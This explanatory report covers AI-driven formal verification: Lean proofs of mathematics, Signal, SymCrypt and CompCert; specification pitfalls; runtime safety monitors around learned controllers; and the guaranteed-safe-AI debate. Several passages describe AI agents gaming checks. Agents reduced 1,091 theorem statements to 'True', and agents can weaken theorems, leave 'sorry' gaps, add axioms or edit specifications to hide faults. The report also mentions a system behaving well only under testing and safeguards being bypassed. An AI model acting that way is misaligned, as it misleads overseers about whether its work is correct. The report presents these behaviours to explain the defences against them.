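By 2026, systems could achieve such results without a specially trained model. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, built a system called EasyProver around Anthropic's general-purpose model Fable 5. An agent can hand parts of a problem to other agents, which return only their results. This keeps hundreds of failed attempts out of the main agent's memory. The hardest proofs used more than 300 agents. EasyProver proved all six problems from the 2026 Olympiad and 669 of the 672 in PutnamBench, a collection from a competition for university students.

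### Proofs too long to read

AI systems have since moved from competition problems to famous theorems. Ye and colleagues list a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem among the achievements of AI agents. Mathematicians already accepted the theorem, so the formal proof mainly shows that agents can formalize a very long argument. A reader can check in a minute that the Lean statement matches the theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number larger than 2.

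The Riemann hypothesis had no accepted proof before Alpöge's announcement on November 20, 2026. Hindustan Times reports that he published only the Lean code, without a conventional proof, and that the code passed a check a day later. A reviewer doesn't have to read all 17 million lines, but someone does have to read the final statement and the definitions it uses. These are a very small part of the code, since the hypothesis concerns where one particular function equals zero. Several up-to-date kernels should also check the proof. Even if all of this succeeds, mathematicians will know that the hypothesis is true without necessarily understanding why.

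Many of the results in the 722 mathematical manuscripts OpenAI released in October 2026 have formal proofs, including a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis (Wang, Chen and colleagues, *CompCert4Lean*, 2026). For the others, the only check is an expert who reads the argument. OpenAI itself warned that these unformalized results could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). The same model may have produced both kinds of manuscript, but only those with Lean proofs come with anything close to a guarantee of correctness.

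Lean proofs also differ in how much has to be trusted without proof. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) concerns the smallest number of multiplications needed to multiply two 3x3 grids of binary digits. The proof uses compiled programs to check a huge number of cases, so those programs have to be trusted too. Lean finds them by name, without confirming that they match the current definitions. In a small test with an out-of-date program, the researchers obtained a "proof" of a contradiction. They therefore repeated a sample of the real calculations with a method that avoids the compiled library but runs 45 to 200 times more slowly. They completed 382 of the 744 selected batches, or about half a percent of the total.

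### Signal's encryption

The same models can prove properties of software. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, November 10, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal. WhatsApp and Google Messages also use Signal's protocol.

The agents worked on libsignal, the encryption library, compiled for 64-bit Arm processors. The proof is about the machine instructions, so it doesn't depend on the compiler that produced them. It covers how two phones agree on a shared secret, even if one is offline, and how they keep changing keys during a conversation, which limits the damage if someone steals a key. The specified properties include secrecy, authentication and the protection of messages sent before and after a temporary break-in.

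According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), human experts worked with AI models on the specifications and reviewed every one. The agents then wrote the proofs, audited them and picked out 1% of the codebase for people to examine. The whole process took four weeks. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports 1.2 million lines of Lean about the protocol and 5.3 million connecting it to the machine instructions. DeepMind's own summary gives a lower figure of over three million lines of proof.

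The lines that people have to trust matter more than either total. Libnanews' *Signal* puts these at about 26,000, and they describe the required properties and how the machine works. If 6.5 million is the right total, there are about 250 lines of proof for each trusted line. The proof also assumes that the low-level cryptographic components behave as specified. It covers the library on one kind of processor, and Tom's Hardware points out that if malicious code elsewhere in the app copied messages, the proof probably wouldn't reveal it.

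A proof can succeed because the code is right or because the specification is too weak. To check which, the researchers put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the library. In both cases, the system proved that the faulty version was insecure. This is good evidence that the specifications exclude some bugs, but two known bugs can't show that they exclude every unknown one. The analysis found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of the current code it covered, according to a Wired report quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026).

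### Microsoft's cryptographic library

Experts have to work out security goals like Signal's, but many cryptographic algorithms already have a published standard. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, used such standards as the specification for parts of SymCrypt, the library that provides cryptography for Windows. They copied the standards into Lean almost line by line so a reviewer can compare the two. The tool Aeneas translated the library's code from the programming language Rust into Lean, and agents proved that the translated code does what the standards require.

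One example is a simplified function that finds the remainder after dividing a number x by 3,329. Division is slow, so the code multiplies x by 1,290,168 and drops the last 32 binary digits of the product, which gives the number of times 3,329 goes into x. It then subtracts that many 3,329s from x. The theorem states that if x is less than 6,658, the function returns the right remainder and doesn't crash. Any proof about code that calls this function must first show that x is less than 6,658.

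The project uses 237,000 lines of Lean to cover 16,700 lines of Rust. People reviewed the transcribed standards, the descriptions of special processor instructions and the main theorems, but they didn't need to read the proofs. The transcribed standards can run as programs, so the researchers tested them on official examples. They also proved properties that the original standards only describe, such as decryption reversing encryption. Verification revealed minor flaws in code that Microsoft had already deployed.

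The trusted base is still large and includes the Rust compiler, Aeneas, Lean's kernel and some compiled proof tools. The theorems also don't cover side channels, which let an attacker work out a secret from clues such as how long a calculation takes. Microsoft tests the compiled library for these separately. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes the first public release, with proofs for two algorithms that preview versions of Windows already use.

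### Moving a verified compiler

Wang and colleagues moved the core of the verified compiler CompCert from Rocq to Lean, starting with about 149,000 lines of Rocq. One expert directed teams of agents for about six weeks, and the agents completed all 4,908 proofs on the list. Only three of the expert's 1,071 messages gave technical direction. The first verified version of CompCert had taken about three person-years.

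The specification, taken from the original, requires that if compilation succeeds, the compiled program does only what the C program allows. The trusted base is also mostly the same. It still includes the descriptions of C and of the processor, and the unproved steps before and after the verified core. But Lean's kernel and compiler replace Rocq's equivalents, and a new, unproved component passes data between the old and new parts.

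Nobody has proved that the Lean version states the same theorem as the Rocq version. The evidence that it does comes from reviews, many by other AI agents, and from tests. For 18,807 programs, the two compilers produced identical results at all nine stages the researchers compared.

Wang and colleagues then gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours to make each compiler produce faster programs while preserving its correctness theorem. On a set of small tests, programs from the improved Lean compiler ran in 11.7% less time than those from the original, and programs from the improved Rocq compiler ran in 2.3% less. Each compiler had only one trial, so the results can't establish that Lean caused the larger improvement. But they do show that extra computation can make compiled programs faster while the compiler remains proven correct.

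### What proofs cost now

Agents have greatly reduced the human work of formal verification. *CSLib* (2026) cites an earlier verified system that needed over 20 person-years of proof effort. Ho and colleagues took about six months to verify one component of an encryption algorithm. They can now specify, write and verify a whole additional algorithm with about a week of an agent's time and a few days of human review. They decline to give a general productivity figure because their tools and the agents both changed during the project.

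The proofs themselves haven't become consistently shorter:

| Software | Lines of code | Lines of proof development | Lines of proof per line of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, before AI | 8,700 | 200,000 | 23 |
| SymCrypt | 16,700 | 237,000 | 14 |
| SafeJIT | 6,476 | 485,000 | 75 |
| One function in liblzma | 338 | 183,268 | 542 |

These projects prove different things, so the ratios are only a rough guide. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes an engine that compiles programs while they run, with separate proofs down to the machine code of two types of processor. The engine's ratio was 45 before its developers added optimizations. The proof grew fastest with those optimizations, since faster code is often harder to reason about.

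The last row comes from *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026). Liblzma is a widely used compression library written in C. The 338 lines expand to 1,934 before verification, which brings the ratio down to 95. The project's proofs took agents 1,595 sessions over 70 days, and checking a single file could take hours and 20 gigabytes of memory. The researchers also had to rewrite the function's unusual control flow because their tools couldn't handle it, so the proof applies to the rewritten version. They also found that the library does arithmetic on a null pointer when it receives no input, which the C standard leaves undefined.

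### Whether the statement says what people meant

As proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty shifts to the specification. Most of the work on Signal went into specifications, and Tom's Hardware quotes the researchers as concluding that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove".

A specification can easily omit a necessary requirement. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and a sound checker will accept a proof that it does. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

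An agent can make this kind of mistake on a large scale. When agents translated CompCert's theorems into Lean, they reduced 1,091 of the statements to "True", which can be proved in one step. The code still compiled. Wang and colleagues found the problem only because they had the statements compared with the originals before the main work on the proofs began. Further rounds of review and repair followed.

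Agents also have an incentive to weaken theorem statements, since an easier theorem is quicker to prove. Ganguly and colleagues name two other shortcuts. An agent can leave a gap with the Lean command "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without proof, or it can add whatever it needs as a new axiom. EasyProver blocks all three. It freezes the file up to the end of the theorem's statement, so the agent can change only the proof. A separate program then recompiles the file, rejects any gaps and allows only axioms on an approved list.

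The agents in the liblzma project worked under similar rules. If an agent decided that a statement could not be proved, it could propose an exact correction and explain why the correction was true of the code, but a person had to approve it. Human approval matters because a statement may be impossible to prove because the code is wrong, and an agent that could edit the specification itself could hide the fault by describing the faulty behaviour as correct.

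Freezing a statement doesn't help if it was wrong from the start, but trying to disprove it can. In a second project, Ganguly and colleagues had one agent write statements, some intentionally false, about 2,045 programs, while another tried to prove or refute each statement. A refutation of a statement that was meant to be true exposes an error in the statement or the program. EasyProver proved 1,054 of a sample of 2,000 statements within 30 minutes each, so proofs about realistic programs are still much harder for it than competition mathematics. Neither a proof nor a refutation reveals that a statement is true but irrelevant. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that, for a set of formalized theorems with no gaps or extra axioms, a person still has to judge whether each Lean statement matches the conjecture in the title.

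Machine translation from ordinary language into formal statements is too unreliable to replace a person. AlphaProof's translator succeeded on the first attempt for 60% of a representative set of Olympiad problems, and for 81% of those in algebra. Newer models are probably better, but Olympiad problems are short and precisely worded, and documents that describe what software should do are usually longer and vaguer.

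Sometimes people don't need to write a specification because an existing program can serve as one. Ye and colleagues asked agents to make existing programs faster and prove that the new version gives the same result as the old one on every input. Agents succeeded for 156 of 189 small programs, in one case by replacing a search through an exponentially growing number of possibilities with a table of earlier results. They also sped up 47 of 51 uses of larger applications, though only by about 12% on average across all 51. The proof guarantees that the new version adds no errors, but any errors in the original remain. The larger applications were also translated from other languages, and only tests check that the translations match the programs people actually use.

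Someone has to decide what most other software should do. Metz, a New York Times journalist, observes that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using an application. A proof checker can't add a requirement that nobody thought of.

### When a model translates every answer

Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, generally available since August 2025, that compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written policy. A language model first turns the policy into logical rules, which the customer can test and correct. Each time the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the exchange into the same logical form. A solver then works out whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them or is merely consistent with them.

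Suppose a policy gives parental leave to anyone who has worked at the company for at least 12 months. If an employee says she has worked there for 11 months and the chatbot tells her that she qualifies, the solver will find the contradiction. But if she says she has been there "about a year", the verdict depends on whether the translation treats that as 12 months. If the translation is wrong, the verdict can be wrong even when the solver's logic is perfect. To reduce this risk, the service translates the same text several times and checks whether the translations agree, but they will also agree if the models misread a phrase in the same way.

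Amazon advertises up to 99% verification accuracy. Suppose a chatbot gives wrong answers 10% of the time, and Amazon's service approves every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 answers, it would approve 90,000 right ones and 100 wrong ones, so about 0.1% of the approved answers would be wrong. Many companies would welcome that improvement, but it is a statistical result, and distribution shift can undermine it.

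## Proved safety monitors around learned controllers

A proof checker can keep rejecting answers until it gets a good one, but a self-driving car keeps moving while its computer looks for a better action. Engineers therefore give such systems a safe action to fall back on, and use a proof to decide when the system has to take it. The proof covers a particular hazard, such as hitting an obstacle ahead, and the learned part of the system needs no proof.

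### The Simplex architecture

The standard design, Simplex, dates from the 1990s, according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017). It has three parts, which *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes:

- A high-performance controller chooses the actions in normal operation. It can be a neural network, and nobody has to prove anything about it.
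- A simple fallback controller can always keep the system safe, for example by stopping it. Engineers prove that it can.
- A runtime monitor checks each action that the high-performance controller proposes, and switches to the fallback if the action could lead to a state from which the fallback can't recover.

The monitor has to act before the danger becomes obvious. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit the wall, but no brakes can stop it in time. A state therefore counts as safe only if the fallback can prevent an accident from that point on.

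The safety argument has three steps:

1. The system starts in a safe state.
2. The monitor permits a learned action only if it can't cause an accident before the next check and will leave the system in a safe state at that check.
3. Otherwise the fallback takes over, and the proof about the fallback shows that the system stays in a safe state.

By induction, the system is safe at every check, however long it runs. The proof doesn't depend on how the learned controller chooses its actions, so it would hold even if an adversary had trained the controller.

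This approach avoids the main obstacle to proofs about trained networks. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the safety proof gets no harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when they change the controller. Developers can therefore keep scaling up and retraining the learned controller. A better controller will probably need the fallback less often, but the guarantee stays the same.

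### A braking example

Suppose a car is driving at speed v towards a stationary obstacle. It can accelerate at a rate of at most a and brake at a rate of at least b, and the monitor checks it every ε seconds. The car can stop within v²/(2b) metres, so it is in a safe state if the obstacle is at least that far away.

If the monitor lets the car accelerate, the car can travel up to εv + aε²/2 metres before the next check, and its speed can rise to v + aε. Stopping from that speed takes (v + aε)²/2b metres. Adding the two distances gives the least room the car must have before the monitor can let it accelerate:

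v²/2b + (a/b + 1)(aε²/2 + εv).

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with b = 5 m/s², a = 2 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s, this is about 42.8 metres. Braking takes 40 metres of that, and the other 2.8 allow for what the car might do before the next check.

The formula covers every combination of speed and distance, but only if the car brakes as hard as the formula assumes. If a wet road reduces braking to 3 m/s², stopping takes 66.7 metres, so a car that starts braking 42.8 metres from the obstacle will hit it at about 12 metres per second. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to this car because its assumption about braking is false.

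Engineers could assume the weaker braking from the start. The monitor would then require 70 metres before letting the car accelerate at this speed, even on a dry road. The car would be safe on wet roads but would accelerate less often everywhere, and its braking on ice could still be weaker than assumed.

### Checking advice to pilots

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to tell pilots when to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It belongs to the same family as ACAS Xu, but its advice comes from a huge table of scores instead of neural networks. A computer calculated the scores by optimizing the expected outcome of each piece of advice. The table is not a learned controller in the usual sense, but it raises the same problem because it performs well on average and is too complex to verify directly.

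In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. For each type of climb or descend advice, they described a set of positions and speeds and proved that a pilot who follows the advice from any of them will avoid a near collision, defined as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of another aircraft. The proof assumes that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed, and that the pilot responds within a set time and with at least a set acceleration.

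The researchers then compared these safe regions with a development version of the table. Checking all 648 billion stored situations took about eight days on a cluster of ten computers. In about 15 billion situations, the table's advice did not meet the proved condition although other advice would have. Many of these were harmless, because ACAS X could correct its advice a few seconds later. The researchers therefore proved a second condition that allows for one correction. Depending on the assumptions about the pilot, between 32 million and 899 million situations failed this condition, or at most 0.14% of the total. Some of these may still be safe, since the proved conditions are stricter than necessary.

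At least one type of failure was a real fault. In the researchers' example, an aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute. A second aircraft, 4,000 feet away and 600 feet higher, is descending at 1,500 feet per minute. If neither changes course, they pass about 560 feet apart vertically. But the table advises the first pilot not to climb. If the pilot obeys at once and receives no further advice, the two aircraft come within 100 feet of each other. The ACAS X team had independently found the same behaviour in simulations and was already correcting it.

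Jeannin and colleagues describe their comparison as a thorough test of the table, not a verification. It covered only the situations stored in the table, while ACAS X also estimates scores for situations in between. It also assumed that the positions of both aircraft were known exactly. The comparison was done on the ground, without a monitor that could overrule the table in flight.

Later work drops the assumption that the other aircraft flies straight. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, treat the encounter as a game in which the other pilot can change course at any time, even in the worst possible way. They prove that from certain starting positions the first pilot always has a response that avoids a near collision. The proof still requires a limit on how sharply the other aircraft can manoeuvre, because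 no response is guaranteed to escape a more agile aircraft.

*Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that the earlier ACAS X proof took hundreds of hours of human effort. It presents a method that automatically derives an explicit description of the safe region.

### A fallback in service

The best evidence from operational use for the monitor-and-fallback design comes from fighter aircraft. The US Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, in 2014. The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up, and compares this path with a digital terrain map. If the path would come too close to the ground, the system takes control and flies the manoeuvre.

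Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The main controller here was a human pilot, so the rescue doesn't show how well the design works with a learned controller. The system does show why engineers can't make a monitor as cautious as possible. Its designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The designers therefore wanted it to act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained for a recovery. They chose this figure after a study in which pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they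 became uncomfortable.

Auto GCAS also stays inactive during landing and refuelling, and when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Hobbs and colleagues give its reliability as 98%. That makes it a valuable rescue system, but pilots still have to avoid the ground themselves.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) combined the design with neural networks in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. They don't require a proof about the fallback, because their monitor checks the fallback's plans while the system is running. In simulations of groups of F-16s, neural networks sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the monitor guaranteed that the aircraft did not collide. This guarantee depends on how accurately the equations describe the simulated aircraft.

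### Shields for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. It may try dangerous actions before it learns to avoid them, so a penalty for crashing comes too late to prevent the first crash. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adds a monitor called a shield, which works both during and after training.

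The method computes the shield from a safety rule and a simplified model of the surroundings. It treats them as a game between the system and an environment that may do anything the model allows. An algorithm finds every state from which the system can follow the rule forever, and the shield blocks only actions that could lead out of those states. In one example, a water tank must never run dry, and its inflow valve must stay open or closed for at least three steps after each change. When the tank is low, the shield must stop the learner from closing the valve, because the tank might run dry before the valve could open again.

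All the experiments were simulations. In one, a car learned to drive around a block. Without a shield it was still crashing at the end of training, but with a shield it never crashed and learned faster. In the video game Seaquest, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, without lowering the score. The shields for the car, the water tank and two small grid worlds each took about two seconds or less to compute.

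Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded system can break the safety rule only if its surroundings do something that the model of them excludes. They call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, but say it is unavoidable because without some model there is no way to know which actions are dangerous in which situations. The model can still be coarse, leaving out everything that doesn't affect the safety rule.

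*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the model automatically, so the user doesn't have to write or even read it. In one of its simulated grid worlds, the learner has to reach a goal on slippery ground without sliding into lava. Because even a careful move can end in a slip, the shield uses a threshold on the probability of disaster, which gives a weaker guarantee than ruling it out. Automatic generation works because the simulator's rules are available. No complete list of rules exists for a road or a hospital, so somebody still has to write the model and check that it is accurate.

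### When the model is wrong

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer propose justified speculative control, a method that also covers what to do when the model fails. It uses two monitors, both with machine-checked proofs. The first checks whether the safety proof allows a proposed action. The second checks whether the system's last movement fits the model's equations. As long as the movement fits, the learner can choose only actions the proof allows. If it doesn't fit, the learner may try anything, because the proof no longer gives a reason to think the allowed actions are safer than the others.

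On the wet road, the second monitor would quickly detect the problem, because a tenth of a second of braking would reduce the car's speed by only 0.3 metres per second instead of the expected 0.5 or more. But by then the car might already be too close to stop in time. Fulton and Platzer's theorem guarantees safety only while the surroundings match the model.

They tested the method on a simple simulation of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The learner found safe behaviour sooner with the monitors. Where the model was wrong, rewarding the learner for returning to conditions that fitted the model reduced the number of unsafe states but did not guarantee safety. They describe these results as preliminary.

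*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) warns that a learner trained within a monitor's proved limits can come to depend on the monitor's corrections and can't learn any useful behaviour outside the proved set.

Several later projects try to make the model less rigid. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) changes the equations, the control program and the safety proof together, so that a revised model comes with its own proof. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) extends Fulton and Platzer's method by using proofs with adjustable parameters, and gives the example of a train that has to brake in time. If braking strength were such a parameter, a car could start with a cautious value and relax it as evidence about the road came in, but its safety would then depend on that evidence being right.

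Engineers can also check a network against the monitor's condition before deployment. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) explains that a network proved to always satisfy the condition can run without a monitor. A failed proof attempt may reveal unsafe behaviour that never appeared in tests. However, realistic models of motion lead to complicated conditions, which makes verification harder.

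### Rules for keeping a safe distance

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, wants every driverless car to meet an explicit safety standard. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). According to *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), the rules should prevent all accidents if all cars follow them.

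The rule for following another car resembles the braking example, but the front car also needs some distance to stop, so the required gap is the distance from the earlier formula minus the front car's shortest stopping distance. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second and the front car can brake at up to 8 m/s², it needs at least 25 metres to stop. The car behind must leave a gap of 42.8 − 25 = 17.8 metres. The rule assumes a limit on how hard the front car can brake, so this gap is too short if the front car hits a fallen tree and stops almost instantly.

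*Algorithmic Ethics* notes that the original RSS proposal did not express its rules in formal logic, so nobody could mechanically derive their consequences. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) translates part of RSS into KeYmaera X and proves that cars following it don't collide in the direction of travel. The researchers converted the proved model into Python code by steps that preserve the safety proof. They tested the code in simulation, using monitors to check whether the cars moved as the model predicts. The proof doesn't cover sideways collisions, and the researchers didn't test a learned driver on a real road.

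### Sensors, margins and missing hazards

A proved monitor can still act on false measurements. If a sensor overestimates the distance to an obstacle by at most 5 metres, engineers can add 5 metres to the required distance. But if a learned vision system doesn't detect the obstacle, the monitor will let the car accelerate towards it. The proof therefore shows that the car is safe provided its vision system detects every obstacle, and the evidence that it does is usually statistical.

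Designers have responded by applying Simplex to perception too. In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), learned and safety components interpret sensor data together. The paper recommends combining different algorithms or types of sensor, because identical copies tend to share design faults. This should make missed obstacles rarer, but different sensors can still fail together, for instance in heavy snow. Monitoring is harder when a network turns sensor readings directly into steering and braking, since it may never produce an explicit distance for a monitor to check. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) discusses how to extend safety proofs to such networks.

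Safety margins also reduce performance. Hobbs and colleagues note that the safe regions engineers can calculate are often much smaller than the true ones, so a monitor may intervene when there is no danger. Sudden switches to the fallback can also wear out equipment and disturb passengers. One remedy is to choose the safe action closest to the one the learned controller proposed. At 42.4 metres, the car in the braking example doesn't have enough room to accelerate fully, but it can coast until the next check because coasting requires only 42 metres. *Synergistic Simplex* cites an earlier system in which the safe controller passes some information to the learned one to reduce unnecessary fallbacks.

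A monitor prevents only the hazards that someone has specified. The Seaquest shield managed the submarine's oxygen but did not stop other objects from destroying it. A car that always brakes in time for obstacles ahead may still be hit from behind, possibly because it braked. The Auto GCAS designers tried to foresee such side effects, so many of their requirements list situations in which the system must not act.

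Supporters of these monitors don't present them as a complete solution. Hobbs and colleagues say that engineers using a monitor should still have some confidence in the main controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends monitors especially because complete verification of realistic learned systems is still infeasible. In its proposed design, engineers use testing to find ways the system fails, verification to prove safety conditions, and the monitor to enforce those conditions during operation. They can then add a rule for each new hazard found in testing, if they can state the hazard precisely and the sensors can detect it.

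## Whether safety in the physical world can be specified and proved

A monitor that stops a car from hitting an obstacle needs only a few equations about speed and braking. Some researchers want proofs to cover far more, including harm a very capable AI system could do by giving advice, writing software or operating laboratory equipment. Critics doubt that anyone can define harm precisely enough in such cases, or predict an action's effects well enough to prove it safe.

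### No action without a proof

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) starts from the fact that even a superintelligent machine can't prove a false theorem. It proposes building dangerous equipment to work only after it receives a valid proof that the requested action is safe. A drone would need such a proof before taking off, a computer chip before running an AI program, and a DNA synthesis machine before making a product. The AI system would have to find the proof, but the program that checks it could be very short. One such program for Metamath, a language for mathematical proofs, has 300 lines of code.

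Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that safety requires proof. A computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a hostile AI system may find that way. The first step is correct, because either the computer can reach a state that breaks the rule, or a complete list of the states it can reach proves that it can't. But that list may be too long for any machine to produce, and a system can be safe without anyone having a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro reply that without a proof, people would have to rely on evidence, which a clever adversary can manipulate. Fetzer's objection that a real computer may not behave like its mathematical model also applies.

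They expect that most powerful programs in use will eventually be something other than neural networks. A network would learn a skill, and AI tools would then rewrite the skill as ordinary code with a proof. They think the rewritten version should perform just as well, because networks are powerful because they learn well, not because they are a good way to run what they have learned.

### The three parts of guaranteed safe AI

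Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which makes a broader proposal with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The AI system itself can remain a black box if the verifier checks each of its outputs.

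Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Part | Lowest level | A middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, so the training data contain the only assumptions about the world | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully checked (3) | None needed, because the specification covers every possible world (5) |
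| Safety specification (0–7) | None | Handwritten rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalize (3) | Everything people might want in every situation (7) |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | Automatic search for inputs that make the system fail (4) | A proof short enough for people to read and check (10) |

They consider a verifier strong enough only at level 8 or above. A level 8 verifier can calculate what share of the possible cases it has covered so far, and a level 9 verifier gives a sound limit on the probability of failure. One system can combine several levels, for example by using a precise model of its sensors and a rougher one of the people around it.

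Dalrymple and colleagues accept that tests provide some evidence. They say that if a driverless car covers a million miles without needing help, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. By the rule of three, the upper limit at 95% confidence is three in a million miles. But human drivers may become more aggressive around driverless cars as they get used to them, and the old record would then no longer apply. A powerful AI system is likely to change its surroundings in the same way. Adversaries will also look for inputs that the testers missed. Users got around ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. A system that can recognise a test might also behave well only during tests.

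Some proponents of formal verification compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) draws the opposite lesson, because engineers' models estimate how likely a bridge is to fail, and nobody treats those estimates as guarantees.

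### A DNA synthesis service

Suppose a company makes DNA to order, and the law requires that it never make a dangerous product.

The specification could be narrow, such as a list of products that the machine must refuse to make. Programmers can write this rule precisely, and Dalrymple and colleagues include machines that provably can't make certain pathogens among their easy early goals. But a list leaves out dangers that nobody has identified. In a more ambitious example, they want the service to refuse anything that could contribute to harming people's health, but still accept orders with beneficial uses. Without the requirement to accept beneficial orders, a useless machine that refused everything would meet the specification. Whether a product contributes to harm depends partly on what customers do with it, so Dalrymple and colleagues require the risk to be below a cautious limit rather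 than zero, and someone has to choose that limit.

The list needs hardly any world model, but the ambitious version needs one that relates the structure of any possible product to its effects on people. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough, because those effects also depend on facts about the human body that scientists have to measure. They propose inferring these facts from data and allowing for the uncertainty.

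Dickson thinks that precise predictions would require simulating an entire human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of this kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Scientists also lack the measurements that such a simulation would need. When scientists at Google mapped a millionth of a human brain, they produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so mapping a whole brain at the same level of detail would produce about 1.4 million petabytes. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a safety proof would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

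A reader commenting on Dickson's essay objects that checking for specific harmful products doesn't require any such simulation. This is a good defence of the list but not of the ambitious version. A rough model might be enough for the ambitious version too if the machine rejected every order that lacked strong evidence of harmlessness. It would then reject many useful orders, and its safety would depend on how good the evidence was.

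The narrow case is the easiest to verify, because proving that control software refuses every item on a list is ordinary program verification. But customers and regulators also need to know that the machine in the building matches the one in the proof. Dickson points out that the machine in the building could have a manufacturing defect or a hidden modification, and expects that guaranteeing a match would require intensive, continuous inspections. Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering. They list the theory needed to prove that such hardware works among the unsolved problems.

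### Can the world model be accurate enough?

Dickson gives an example of how much verified software can contribute to a physical task. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. About half of Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk. On these figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to 40%, which would be a valuable improvement but would leave the other risks in place.

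Dalrymple and colleagues have several replies to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. One is that the guarantee can take errors in the model into account. Suppose a plan has n steps, the model shows that the plan is safe, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The plan is then safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

This is the same calculation as for a program with many components. It is sound, but someone has to establish ε by comparing the model with observations. For a very small ε, that takes as much data as testing the system directly, and the observations must come from similar conditions.

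They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because an attacker only needs to predict how one successful plan will unfold, while a verifier has to account for every way an action could cause harm.

Their most general reply is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least means writing them down so that others can challenge them. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for random software testing, thinks developers would still have to show that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

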